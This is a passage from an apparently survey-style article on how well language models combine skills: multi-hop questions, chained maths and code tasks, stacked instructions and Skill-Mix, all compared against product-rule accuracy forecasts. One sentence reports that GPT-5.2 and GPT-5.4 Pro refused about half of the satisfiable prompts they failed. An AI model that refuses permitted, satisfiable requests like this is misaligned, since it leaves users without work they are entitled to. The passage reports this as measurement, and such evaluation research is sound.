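When answering directly, models got each of the first three steps right 85 to 91% of the time, but the fourth and last only 66 to 68% of the time. To test whether mistakes accumulating along the chain caused this drop, Gu and colleagues ran the steps once with the correct answers to earlier steps supplied and once with the model's own answers.

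The models got the fourth and last step wrong 28.3% of the time with correct inputs and 33.0% of the time with their own. Inherited mistakes therefore added 4.7 points, and the large majority of errors on that step would have happened anyway. The effect might be bigger with open-ended answers. Here, a model that reaches the last step with the wrong number of years may find that none of the four parties fits and guess, which gives it a one in four chance of answering correctly.

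The step accuracies in the table seem to include errors carried over from earlier steps, because the three models' average error rate on the last step is 33.1%, almost exactly the rate when they work from their own earlier answers. Multiplying such accuracies counts some errors twice, as with the two agents in a handoff. Using the last step's error rate on correct inputs instead would raise the direct baselines by about three points.

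Answer format matters more than any of these corrections. With chain of thought, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73% when choosing from four options, but only 15% when its answer had to match the reference word for word. That was lower than the 21% it scored without chain of thought. Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so it probably understates what the model knew. A baseline from multiple-choice steps is of little use for predicting an exact-match score.

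### What written reasoning repairs

A model can avoid the problems inside the network by writing down the bridge entity. Once it has written "Stevie Wonder", the name is part of its input, and the model can start the second lookup from the bottom layer, just as it would for a single-fact question. This would explain why the models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned could combine invented facts from separate documents only when they wrote out the intermediate step.

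Chain of thought does not supply missing facts. In Omanic, it added 21.9 points on questions where the model answered all four single steps correctly. The gain shrank with each step the model missed and disappeared at three. Chain of thought also raised accuracy on the single steps, from about 67% to 79% on the last one, so part of the improvement on whole questions came from answering the steps more accurately.

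Models that reason before answering still fail to combine some known facts. With a budget of 2,000 reasoning tokens, OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18% on Khandelwal and Pavlick's four tasks, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, which answered directly. DeepSeek's reasoning model had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for its counterpart without reasoning. The prompts left the relations unstated, so some of the remaining gap could come from models misinterpreting the question.

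A model also has to break the question up correctly. Meng and colleagues collected cases where a model had answered both sub-questions correctly but not the whole question, and found that telling it to think step by step helped only partly. Giving it the sub-questions one after the other raised its average score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, from 7% to 40%. Some of that rise would be expected on any second attempt, because the questions were chosen from those the model had failed, but the method also improved results on the full set. Users don't normally supply the sub-questions, so the higher score is better read as showing how much the model loses by not finding them itself.

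Basu (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, tested models on 301 questions about patients' health records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 31% correct on one-step questions to 18% on four-step questions, and GPT-5.4 fell from 38% to 24%. Extended reasoning did not significantly flatten Claude's decline, which suggests that it brought no special benefit for longer chains. The evidence is weak, because the models saw only the first 8,000 characters of each record and missed most of the one-step questions too. The product rule also doesn't fit these steps. Four independent lookups at 31% each would all succeed about 1% of the time, far below Claude's 18%, so the four-step questions were not made of four questions like the one-step ones. The number of steps in a question is therefore no substitute for measured accuracy on those steps.

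## Mathematics and programming problems joined together

Mathematics and code suit tests of composition because an evaluator can build composite tasks from problems that already have checked answers. In 2023, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to near zero as the numbers got longer. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found similar declines on logic puzzles and on a problem of choosing numbers from a list. They broke each task into small operations, such as one-digit products and carries, and argued that because each operation can go wrong, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the number of operations grows.

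That is the product rule, but it doesn't fit all of their results. When they fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication examples, it became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. With a constant error rate per operation, accuracy would have declined gradually as problems grew, rather than dropping suddenly beyond the sizes in the training data.

In 2024, Hosseini and colleagues joined pairs of grade-school word problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. In one pair, the first problem asks how many female unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, and the answer, 6, becomes the size in cubic inches of a locker in the second. Most models' accuracy on pairs was below the product of their accuracies on the separate problems, and the cheaper models in four families fell short by 2 to 12 times as much as their expensive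 counterparts. GPT-4o mini almost matched GPT-4o on single problems but did clearly worse on pairs.

Some models lost accuracy on the first problem because a second one followed it, overlooking details such as the word "each". An unrelated first problem hardly lowered accuracy on the second, but accuracy on the second fell when it depended on the first, even if the model had got the first one right. When Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma 2 model on single problems, its accuracy on pairs rose for the first 100 training steps and then fell, while its accuracy on single problems kept rising.

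### The accuracy law

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, turned the product rule into a hypothesis about how an ideal reasoning model should behave. They define the complexity κ of a question as the smallest number of elementary steps that solves it. Their accuracy law is

A(x) = exp(−λ κ(x)),

where A(x) is the model's accuracy on question x and λ is a constant for that model. The logarithm of accuracy therefore falls in a straight line as complexity rises. If each step succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, then A = s^κ and λ = −ln s. A model with 90% accuracy at some level of complexity should have 81% at twice that level and 73% at three times.

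The law that log accuracy is proportional to complexity follows from two properties. First, accuracy never rises with complexity, so questions of equal complexity must have equal accuracy. Second, the model's accuracy on two independent questions answered together is the product of its accuracies on each. Joining m independent questions of complexity u therefore gives a composite with complexity m × u and m times the log accuracy of one question. Any two levels of complexity have a common multiple, and composites built from either level to reach that multiple must have equal accuracy, so the ratio of log accuracy to complexity is the same for both levels.

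Nobody can compute κ for ordinary questions, so the team tested the two properties separately on ten open models. To test the first, they wrote 40 questions that each repeat an operation between 1 and 30 times. Accuracy fell fairly steadily with the number of repetitions, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.98. This supports the first property but not the exponential form, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores.

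For the second property, they joined 250 pairs of mathematics problems from different subjects, such as algebra and geometry, and measured the total departure from multiplication:

Σ |log A(both) − log A(first) − log A(second)| / Σ |log A(first) + log A(second)|.

A model that followed the law exactly would score zero. The ten models scored between 0.69 and 2.37, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models do not follow the law.

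The evidence is weaker for some models than for others, because the team estimated each accuracy from only eight attempts. If every problem had a true accuracy of 90% and the law held exactly, chance alone would produce a score of nearly 0.9. Four models scored between 0.69 and 0.82, so their departures from the law could be mostly noise. The other six scored 1.17 or more. The score counts results both above and below the baseline, but because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, results above it can contribute at most 1. Those six models must therefore have fallen below the baseline on some pairs.

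Accuracy can fall sharply when two problems are joined. In one example, a model with 1.5 billion parameters always solved a counting problem about cookies and a problem about the remainder of a polynomial when given each alone, but succeeded only 25% of the time when given both at once. It wrote about 2,200 tokens of reasoning for the first problem alone and 3,500 for the second, but only 730 for the pair. After fine-tuning on examples in which the reasoning for a pair was about as long as for the two parts together, it wrote 4,300 tokens and solved the pair 87.5% of the time. The model evidently had both skills before fine-tuning but had cut its reasoning short on the pair.

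*R-Horizon* (2025) extends the test to longer chains. It replaces a number in each problem with an expression such as "the previous answer plus 8", chosen so that the number, and therefore the correct answer, stays the same. A composite counts as correct only if every answer is right. The table shows results for five joined problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The baseline is the average score on single problems raised to the fifth power.

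| Model and competition | One problem | Five problems, predicted | Five problems, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 72% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 67% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 51% | 24.6% |

Qwen's accuracy on single problems was almost the same for both years, but the product rule's prediction for joined problems was about right for 2024 and 38 points too high for the other year. A forecaster who had checked the rule only on the 2024 problems would have trusted it too much.

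*h1* (2025), which trains models on chained school problems, also argues that the product rule is too optimistic. It adds a separate reliability term for skills such as keeping track of intermediate values. In *R-Horizon*, though, models made relatively few mistakes in passing a value from one problem to the next. Errors within the problems grew much faster as the chain got longer, and models often stopped after answering only some of the problems. For those models, most of the shortfall seems to come from solving the component problems less accurately in a chain than alone.

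Training on joined problems helps models solve them. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on single problems scored 57.9% on AIME 2024 problems and 16.7% on pairs of them, half the 33.5% that the product rule predicts. The same model trained on pairs scored 65.4% and 34.1%, and the second score was 80% of the product rule's prediction. The ratio of actual to predicted accuracy before such training would therefore be a poor estimate of the ratio afterwards.

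### Problems that models fail with the steps supplied

A model may also fail a mathematics problem because it fails to identify which steps to take. To separate this from errors in carrying out the steps, Wang and colleagues gave each model the problem alone, with a roadmap of steps written by a stronger model, and with both the roadmap and the correct answer to every step.

On 33 to 48% of the problems, the models solved every listed step but failed the full problem at all three levels of help. Excluding suspected grading errors, the range was 24 to 37%. The team had selected the problems for such failures, so these shares do not apply to ordinary mathematics.

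Supplying the answers to the listed steps rules out mistakes in them, but a model that can solve all of those steps may still lack a skill the problem needs. The roadmaps leave out the final step, which combines the earlier results, because showing it would give away the answer, and the team did not test the models on that step alone. Some roadmaps also skip a step in the middle.

At least one failure clearly came from combining the steps. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model solved each of a problem's two steps in all eight attempts, but failed the full problem in all eight attempts even when given both answers. With the same help, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved the full problem in six of eight attempts, so that help was enough to solve it. Other cases are less certain. The team's audit had labelled 18 problems as genuine failures of composition for one model, but when the team retested them,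 a different model of the same size solved 16 at least once.

On a set of AIME problems, a roadmap of the steps helped a Qwen model, but adding the answers to those steps did not help further. The 38 problems were selected because the model had failed them. In eight new attempts at each, it solved 2 problems without help, 17 with the roadmap, and 15 with the roadmap and the answers. Roadmaps written for other problems raised the number only to 5. In a pilot with ten programming problems, however, adding verified helper functions to the roadmap raised the share of successful attempts from 41% to 89%.

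### Four ways to join programs

*CodeWalk*, by Fang and colleagues, tests two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi-K3, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on four kinds of programming task. It scores each model on tasks with one, two and three parts, and with ten where enough material exists. A program assembles every composite from existing problems and checks that a correct solution exists, so no language model influences which tasks go into the test.

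The table compares the scores with the product baseline, p^n, where p is the model's score on one part. Each pair of figures gives the prediction, then the observed score, in per cent.

| Task and model | One part | Two parts | Three parts | Ten parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair, Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5 | 18.9 / 17.5 | 8.2 / 6.5 | – |
| Bug repair, Kimi-K3 | 82.0 | 67.2 / 61.5 | 55.1 / 43.5 | – |
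| Bug repair, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 / 86.5 | 100.0 / 78.6 | – |
| Proof completion, Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 1.4 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Proof completion, Kimi-K3 | 87.9 | 77.3 / 69.6 | 67.9 / 57.9 | 27.5 / 0.0 |
| Proof completion, GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.0 | 88.4 / 69.0 | 83.1 / 35.0 | 53.9 / 0.0 |
| Complexity analysis, Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8 | 28.9 / 3.8 | 15.6 / 1.3 | 0.2 / 1.3 |
| Complexity analysis, Kimi-K3 | 63.8 | 40.7 / 60.0 | 26.0 / 48.8 | 1.1 / 38.8 |
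| Complexity analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8 | 47.3 / 65.0 | 32.6 / 57.5 | 2.4 / 35.0 |
| Clone equivalence, Qwen3.5-9B | 79.1 | 62.6 / 57.3 | 49.5 / 50.0 | 9.6 / 10.8 |
| Clone equivalence, Kimi-K3 | 95.3 | 90.8 / 87.8 | 86.6 / 90.5 | 61.8 / 73.3 |
| Clone equivalence, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8 | 97.6 / 90.2 | 96.4 / 89.3 | 88.6 / 72.3 |

In bug repair, an agent receives a list of failing tests and real software with up to three bugs, and must make every test pass. Each fix changes a file that another fix also changes. One task combines two bugs in a Python library that prints tables. The first shifts the column headers when the user hides a named index, and the second adds made-up headers to an empty table.

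Qwen's results are within two points of the baseline, so conjunctive scoring alone nearly accounts for them. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed every bug when each appeared alone, but completed only 78.6% of the tasks with three bugs. Fang and colleagues attribute the strong models' extra failures to interference, where an edit for one bug disturbs the code that another depends on, and to the difficulty of finding several causes from one list of failing tests. The prompt does not include the number of bugs.

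A failure counts as an interference error if the model had fixed every bug in the task separately. These errors made up 8% of Qwen's failures, 39% of Kimi's and 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The share was higher for stronger models, but it tends to rise as a model improves on single bugs, so it does not show that stronger models are more prone to interference.

With three bugs, however, the ratio of observed score to baseline is 0.79 for all three models. Qwen's ratio is imprecise because it completed only 11 of 168 tasks, against about 14 predicted by the baseline, but the results are consistent with every model losing about a fifth of its expected successes when three bugs are combined. A constant loss of one fifth would by itself mean that interference caused about 2% of Qwen's failures, 20% of Kimi's and all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The reported shares for Qwen and Kimi are higher, probably in part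 because a model that fixed a bug once may fail on it the next time by chance.

Running out of time or money may explain some of the shortfall too. Each run had the same limits of 100 turns, $1.50 and 25 minutes, whether the agent had one bug to fix or three.

In proof completion, the model annotates a program so that Verus, a proof checker for the Rust language, can confirm that the program meets its specification. The composite problems chain functions together. In one, the first function takes the last letter of each word in a list, and the second checks whether any of those letters is a "z". The annotations must state what each function guarantees about its result. Chaining adds a composition step, because a function's guarantee must also be strong enough to justify the call to the next function and the checks in the code that links them.

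GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% on one function to 35% on chains of three, where the product rule predicts 83%. Linking the functions was only part of the problem. Of the failed three-function programs that Verus rejected, 70% had errors both in the linking code and elsewhere. All of these also used up the ten rounds of repair that the test allows for a chain of any length.

The product rule also predicted the wrong ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Kimi on single functions, but Kimi completed 58% of the three-function chains, compared with 35% for GPT-5.6 Sol. No model completed any ten-function chains, although the baseline for GPT-5.6 Sol was 54%. Verus accepted 19 of GPT-5.6 Sol's ten-function programs, but they failed the final check because they left out parts of the required specification.

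On complexity analysis, by contrast, Kimi and GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above the baseline. The task is to classify how fast a program's running time grows with the size of its input, choosing from seven classes such as "linear" and "quadratic". Both models scored at least 35% on problems with ten parts, where the product rule predicts about 1 or 2%.

This is because the test asks for a single label for the whole program, so a model doesn't have to analyse every part correctly. If it mistakes a constant-time part for a logarithmic one, its answer may still be right because a quadratic part elsewhere determines the label. Guessing also helps, but not enough to explain the result. A model that knew each part as often as GPT-5.6 Sol's single-part score implies, and otherwise guessed evenly among seven labels, would score about 15% on ten parts. Qwen fell far below its baseline at two parts because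 it almost always ran out of time before answering.

In the clone equivalence task, the model judges whether two chains of functions do the same thing. About half the pairs are equivalent. On ten-part chains that differed in one part, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 99% of the time. On equivalent chains, where it had to find every part the same, it was right only 46% of the time, below the 79% baseline derived from its 98% accuracy on single equivalent parts. It increasingly answered "not equivalent" whether or not there was a difference.

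GPT-5.6 Sol's overall 72% therefore depends on the even mix of equivalent and non-equivalent pairs. If nine in ten pairs were equivalent, as they might be for a programmer checking rewritten code, it would be right about 51% of the time. Qwen's scores on this task are close to the product baseline at every length, apparently by coincidence. Guessing would score 50% at any length, and Qwen scored below that on ten parts, where replies that ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict counted as wrong.

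### Bugs fixed one after another

Software maintenance usually involves fixing bugs in sequence, so an agent often works on code it has already changed. For *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) built 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects, nearly all of them three bugs long. They ran seven models in two main ways. In one, the agent started each bug from code with the correct fixes for all earlier bugs. In the other, it started from the code its own earlier fixes had produced.

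The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the earlier fixes were correct and 36.5% when they had to build on their own fixes. The loss came entirely after the first bug. With correct earlier fixes, GPT-5.5 fixed 61% of first bugs, 70% of second bugs and 76% of third bugs. With its own earlier fixes, the rates were 63%, 41% and 28%.

The share of chains in which the agents fixed every bug fell much less, from 20.0% with correct earlier fixes to 17.0% with their own. A bad early fix mostly spoils later bugs in chains the agent has already failed, so the extra failures barely change a score that requires every fix. A firm that needs all three bugs fixed would lose 3 percentage points by letting the agent build on its own work, while a firm that wants as many bugs fixed as possible would lose 22.

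A forecast of complete chains therefore depends heavily on which success rates it uses. Multiplying each model's rates at the three positions when it builds on its own fixes, then averaging across models, gives about 4.5%, far below the observed 17.0%. The same calculation using rates measured when the earlier fixes are correct gives about 23%, which is too high but much closer. The first estimate is too low because it counts the effects of early failures more than once, as with the two agents in a handoff.

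When an agent failed on a later bug, Jin and colleagues checked whether it had fixed the same bug when starting from correct code. It had in 318 of 663 cases (48%), which they call chain errors. Some of these are probably ordinary variation between runs. When the team could trace a chain error to one file, the earlier fix was usually incomplete. In one chain, the correct fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two mentioned in the bug report, and a later test failed because the other changes were missing. Letting the agent keep its record of earlier work raised the average share of bugs fixed only from 36.5% to 36.9%.

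Not all of these failures are the agent's fault, since some later tests depend on changes that nobody could have inferred from the earlier bug reports. The chains are also easier than a random sample, because the team kept only those in which another model had fixed more than half of the bugs when starting from correct code. This selection probably raised the success rate for single bugs more than the rate for complete chains, since it removed chains with many failures but kept those with only one.

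Agents can also complete sequences of steps much more often than the product rule predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests them on long workflows in which each step sends requests to other software. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single steps on average. If errors were independent, it would complete 35% of 20-step workflows, but it completed 72.7%, about what the product rule predicts for six steps. The grader checks only the final result and the earlier results that later steps depend on, so an agent can pass despite some intermediate mistakes. *APIFlow-Bench* suggests that real competence also contributes.

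## Following several instructions at once

Many requests set several requirements for one output, such as an article with a title, fewer than 300 words and no letter "j". A program can often check each requirement in the finished text, so an evaluator can measure in-composite accuracy directly.

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, built two test sets to measure how well models follow several instructions at once. ManyIFEval has 216 writing tasks, each with between one and ten instructions from a list of 15. One task is to write a blog post about sleeping well with exactly two bullet points, at least six uses of the letter "m", at least two placeholders in square brackets and at least 400 words, without the words "reason" or "review". StyleMBPP has 500 short Python problems with up to six style rules: include the MIT open-source licence notice, indent by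 two spaces, describe each function's purpose, avoid certain comparisons, keep lines to 79 characters, and use variable names of at least three characters.

The underlying task stays the same as instructions are added, so harder tasks can't explain a fall in accuracy. The team used only instructions that a single output can satisfy together, and left out those that models rarely followed even alone. Programs checked all the replies. When GPT-4o judged them instead, it passed 65.7% of replies to ten-instruction prompts, while the programs passed 21.3%.

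The table shows the writing results. Each of the two predictions is the average accuracy per instruction raised to the tenth power, so rounding in the average can shift the prediction by several points.

| Model | Accuracy per instruction, alone | Accuracy per instruction, among ten | All ten, predicted from accuracy alone | All ten, predicted from accuracy among ten | All ten, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
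| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 92% | 66% | 43% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 74% | 39% | 5% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 60% | 43% | 38% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |

### Forecasting new combinations

Harada and colleagues fitted several estimators on about half of the prompts and tested their forecasts on the rest. No writing task or programming problem appeared in both halves. For prompts with five writing instructions or three code rules, no combination of instructions appeared in both halves either. The team did not impose this at other counts, and with six code rules it would be impossible, because there is only one way to choose all six. The errors at five writing instructions and three code rules therefore show how well the estimators handle new tasks with unseen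 combinations, whereas at ten instructions and six rules only the tasks are certain to be new.

Let p_i(n) be a model's accuracy on instruction i when the prompt contains n instructions. The main estimates of the chance of obeying all n are:

standalone product = p_1(1) × p_2(1) × … × p_n(1)

in-composite product = p_1(n) × p_2(n) × … × p_n(n)

beta-binomial = α(α + 1)…(α + n − 1) / [(α + β)(α + β + 1)…(α + β + n − 1)]

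logistic = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bn))

The standalone product is the product baseline. The beta-binomial estimate treats all instructions as equally hard but lets the success rate vary from prompt to prompt, which implies some positive dependence between instructions. The logistic curve uses only the number of instructions and assumes that each added instruction multiplies the odds of complete success by the same factor. GPT-4o's odds of complete success fell from 57:43 with five instructions to 21:79 with ten, an average drop of a little over a quarter per added instruction. A fuller version of the curve also accounts for which instructions are in the prompt.

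The next table gives the average size of the error, in percentage points, across GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and three small open models.

| Estimator | Five writing instructions | Ten writing instructions | Three code rules | Six code rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone product | 21 | 34 | 15 | 31 |
| In-composite product | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Beta-binomial | 5 | 6 | 5 | 19 |
| Logistic, number only | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
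| Logistic, number and identity | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Both products assume independent errors, but one uses accuracies measured on each instruction alone and the other uses accuracies measured within the composite. At ten instructions, using the within-composite accuracies cut the prediction error from 34 points to 2. Nearly all of the shortfall therefore came from instructions becoming harder to follow alongside others, rather than from dependence between errors. In the two-factor split, the context factor was well below 1 and the joining factor was close to 1.

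The in-composite product is useful for diagnosing the shortfall, but not for forecasting composite accuracy from the parts. Measuring how often a model obeys a word limit among nine other instructions requires running ten-instruction prompts, and those runs already show how often it obeys all ten. The method can still make limited forecasts, since accuracies from some sets of five instructions predicted success on other sets of five to within about 4 points.

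The logistic curve also needs composite data, but about 50 tasks at each number of instructions were enough for stable estimates, or 500 prompts in total for writing and 300 for code. The errors in the table, however, are for average success at each number of instructions. A curve based only on that number predicts the same success rate for every set of five instructions, so it can't help anyone choose between sets.

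### When one rule collapses

In the code tests, when the only rule was to keep lines within 79 characters, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. With the five other rules in the prompt, the figures fell to 20% and 2%. The licence notice may partly explain the drop. In the usual layout of the MIT licence, one line is 78 characters long, and turning it into a Python comment normally adds two more, which puts it over the limit.

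Predictions based on the average accuracy per rule can greatly overestimate how often a model follows every rule. When Claude had six rules, it still obeyed 80% of them on average, which predicts that it would obey all six 26% of the time (0.8⁶), but it did so only 1% of the time. The prediction has to multiply each rule's own accuracy, because a single rule that almost always fails brings the joint success rate close to zero.

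GPT-4o's accuracy on the code task matched the product rule. Its standalone accuracies on the six code rules multiply to 68%, and it followed all six 68% of the time. On ten writing instructions, however, the same model fell about 33 points short of the product of its standalone accuracies. An evaluator who tested the product rule only on GPT-4o's code and then relied on it for writing would have greatly overestimated how often the model follows all ten instructions.

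### Forecasting longer lists from shorter ones

Harada and colleagues also fitted the logistic curve to results on short lists of instructions and used it to forecast accuracy on longer ones. For ten writing instructions, the average error was 3 points with data on up to nine instructions, 9 points with up to seven, and 15 points with up to five. The six models followed all ten instructions only 19% of the time on average, so an error of 15 points is nearly as large as the accuracy being forecast. For six code rules, the error was 9 points with data on up to five rules and 14 points with up to three.

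Some models' accuracy drops with little warning as instructions are added. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025) tested 20 models on writing business reports that had to include up to 500 given words, and the best model included 68% of them when given all 500. Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then deteriorated quickly, while GPT-4.1 declined linearly. A forecaster can't tell where such a threshold is from results below it.

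### Results from 2026

Harada and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models can follow longer lists of simple rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Five rules, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence, appeared in every list, and the others required or banned particular words.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
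|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |

These rules are probably easier than the writing instructions in ManyIFEval, so the scores are not directly comparable. Accuracy still falls faster than multiplication would predict. If each further ten rules were as hard as the first ten, and accuracy on each rule stayed the same, Claude would obey all the rules 88% of the time with 20 rules and 77% with 40. Most of the added rules were of the easier kind, which makes the shortfall more surprising. Gemini also sometimes failed because it returned a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of an essay when the rules came as prose or a table.

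When constraints are harder, accuracy drops with far fewer of them. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 constraints at a time from a list of 36, all checked by program and screened for compatibility. GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, satisfied 98.4% of constraints when given one at a time, 68.2% when given ten and 53.0% when given twelve. With seven or more, it satisfied all of them less than half the time.

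The models' accuracy on a constraint given alone was a poor guide to how much that accuracy would fall when other constraints were added. On average, the models produced the requested number of sentences almost every time when that was the only constraint, but only 54% of the time across lists of all lengths. Their accuracy at avoiding a given word fell only from 98% to 90%. They avoided a banned letter just 47% of the time when that was the only constraint, and did no worse when there were others.

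Vasileva found that a simple curve described the average accuracy per constraint:

accuracy with k constraints = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1).

A curve fitted to lists of up to eight constraints predicted the models' average on lists of nine to twelve with an error of only 0.2 points, partly because errors for individual models cancel in the average. GPT-5.5's curve starts at 98.4% and falls by 2.7% per added constraint, so it predicts about 73% at twelve constraints, which is 20 points too high. The test also limited most models to 4,096 tokens per reply, which probably exaggerates the decline for models that reason at length. With a higher limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro satisfied every constraint at least half the time on lists of up to four constraints, instead of two.

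### Dependence and interference between instructions

Vasileva argues that failures on different constraints are nearly independent. The correlation between two constraints' results in the same reply averaged 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always succeed or fail together. The largest correlations were about 0.5, between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an acrostic that spells "DREAM" needs five sentences, so a reply with the wrong number of sentences fails both the acrostic and the sentence count.

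Weak correlations between pairs of constraints can still have a large effect on a long list. With eight constraints, raising each model's average accuracy to the eighth power and averaging across models predicts a complete success rate of 1.5%, but the observed rate was 5.7%. Some sets of constraints were probably easier than others, and some failures affected a whole reply at once. For instance, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed, and a refusal can violate most of the constraints together.

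These correlations also cannot rule out interference. If asking for a table always ruined the sentence count, the count would fail in every reply with both constraints, and a result that never varies has no measurable correlation with anything. Such interference lowers in-composite accuracy instead.

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, looked for interference by comparing how often models obeyed both instructions in a pair with the product of the two instructions' individual rates. They did not screen out conflicting pairs, and 15 of the 231 were logically impossible to satisfy. For example, no reply can have both at most 50 words and at least 150, and a reply in the data format JSON cannot also have section headings. Of the possible pairs, about 12% did significantly worse than the product predicted, although the exact number depends on the significance test.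 In one such pair, no reply had both exactly five bullet points and a section headed "Assumptions".

Following one instruction can cause a model to fail several others. GPT-5-mini followed an instruction to write JSON and so failed four of the seven other instructions in the prompt, including one for a section heading and one for lower-case text. With twenty unscreened instructions, it followed only 20% of them on average, compared with 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Part of that decline is due to impossible requests, which Harada and colleagues had deliberately excluded.

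Repeated attempts help less than they would if they were independent. When Vasileva let three models try each prompt five times, the share of prompts with at least one fully correct reply rose by 22 to 24 points at most. Independent attempts would have added 51 to 54 points. Even if failures on different constraints are nearly independent within a reply, a model that fails a prompt once tends to fail it again.

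Kutomanov points out that the number of instructions is also a poor measure of a prompt's difficulty, because some instructions are harder than others and they affect one another. To get a more uniform unit, Kutomanov had GPT-4o mini copy meaningless text while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with about 37 rules, but could handle only about half as many rules when every word needed replacing. The larger GPT-4o followed just 85% of ManyIFEval's instructions when a prompt contained ten. A curve fitted to one kind of instruction may therefore predict accuracy poorly for another, even if the lists are equally long.

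## Tests that combine randomly chosen skills

A model may already have seen the composite tasks on a fixed list, or similar ones. Skill-Mix, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces this risk by drawing each combination at random. It uses 101 language skills that Wikipedia covers, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 topics that are fairly rare in ordinary text, such as sewing, duelling and beekeeping. For each trial, a program draws k skills and one topic, and the model must write a short text on that topic that shows all k skills.

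The prompt includes a definition and an example of every skill, and the model gets a second turn to improve its answer. The text can have at most k − 1 sentences, so at least one sentence usually has to show two skills.

One prompt asks for up to two sentences about sewing that illustrate modus ponens, a red herring and a metaphor. Modus ponens is the argument "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". In an answer modelled on a real one from GPT-4, the writer says that if needles were keys for making melodies, every stitch would be a note, and then asks whether the reader has noticed that the early bird sounds like Mozart. The grader gives credit for the metaphor and the red herring but not for modus ponens, because the text never states that P is true. The grader also gives only half a point for staying on topic.

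The student model writes three texts for each combination of skills. Each text can earn k + 3 points: one for each of the k skills, and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and respecting the length limit. A language model grades each text three times, and the majority decides each point. The main score, a form of conjunctive scoring, is the share of combinations whose best text earns full marks.

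The table shows the percentage of combinations with full marks when GPT-4 was the grader.

| Model and scoring | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, no credit if the text names the skill | 91 | 63 | 45 | 24 | 19 |
| GPT-4, same rule, common skills removed | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
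| LLaMA-2 70B | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

These models are now three years old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Results on other tests predicted these scores poorly. Qwen-14B-Chat, for instance, beat LLaMA-2 70B on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, but earned full marks on only 16% of skill pairs, compared with 28% for LLaMA-2 70B.

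These are pass@3 scores, because only the best of three texts counts. If GPT-4's three attempts at each six-skill combination were independent and equally likely to succeed, its score of 29% would mean that a single attempt succeeded about 11% of the time. The scores also show little sign of dependence between skills. If every text showed each skill independently with a probability of 70%, the best of three would show 85% of the six skills on average, and 31% of combinations would earn full marks. These figures are close to GPT-4's actual results of 84% and 29%.

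### Could the model have memorised the answers?

Yu and colleagues argue that GPT-4 must do more than imitate its training text, because that text could not have contained most of the skill combinations it managed. They compare the share of combinations that GPT-4 can write with an upper limit on the share that already existed. Their conclusion contradicts some critics' description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that only imitate.

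They first estimated how common the skills are. After removing 17 skills that occur in at least 5% of texts, they had GPT-4 look for the remaining skills in random three-sentence pieces of RedPajama, a public collection of training text. On average, a skill appeared in at most 1.44% of pieces and a topic in at most 0.22%. RedPajama has fewer than 50 billion sentences, so a matching piece could begin in fewer than 50 billion places.

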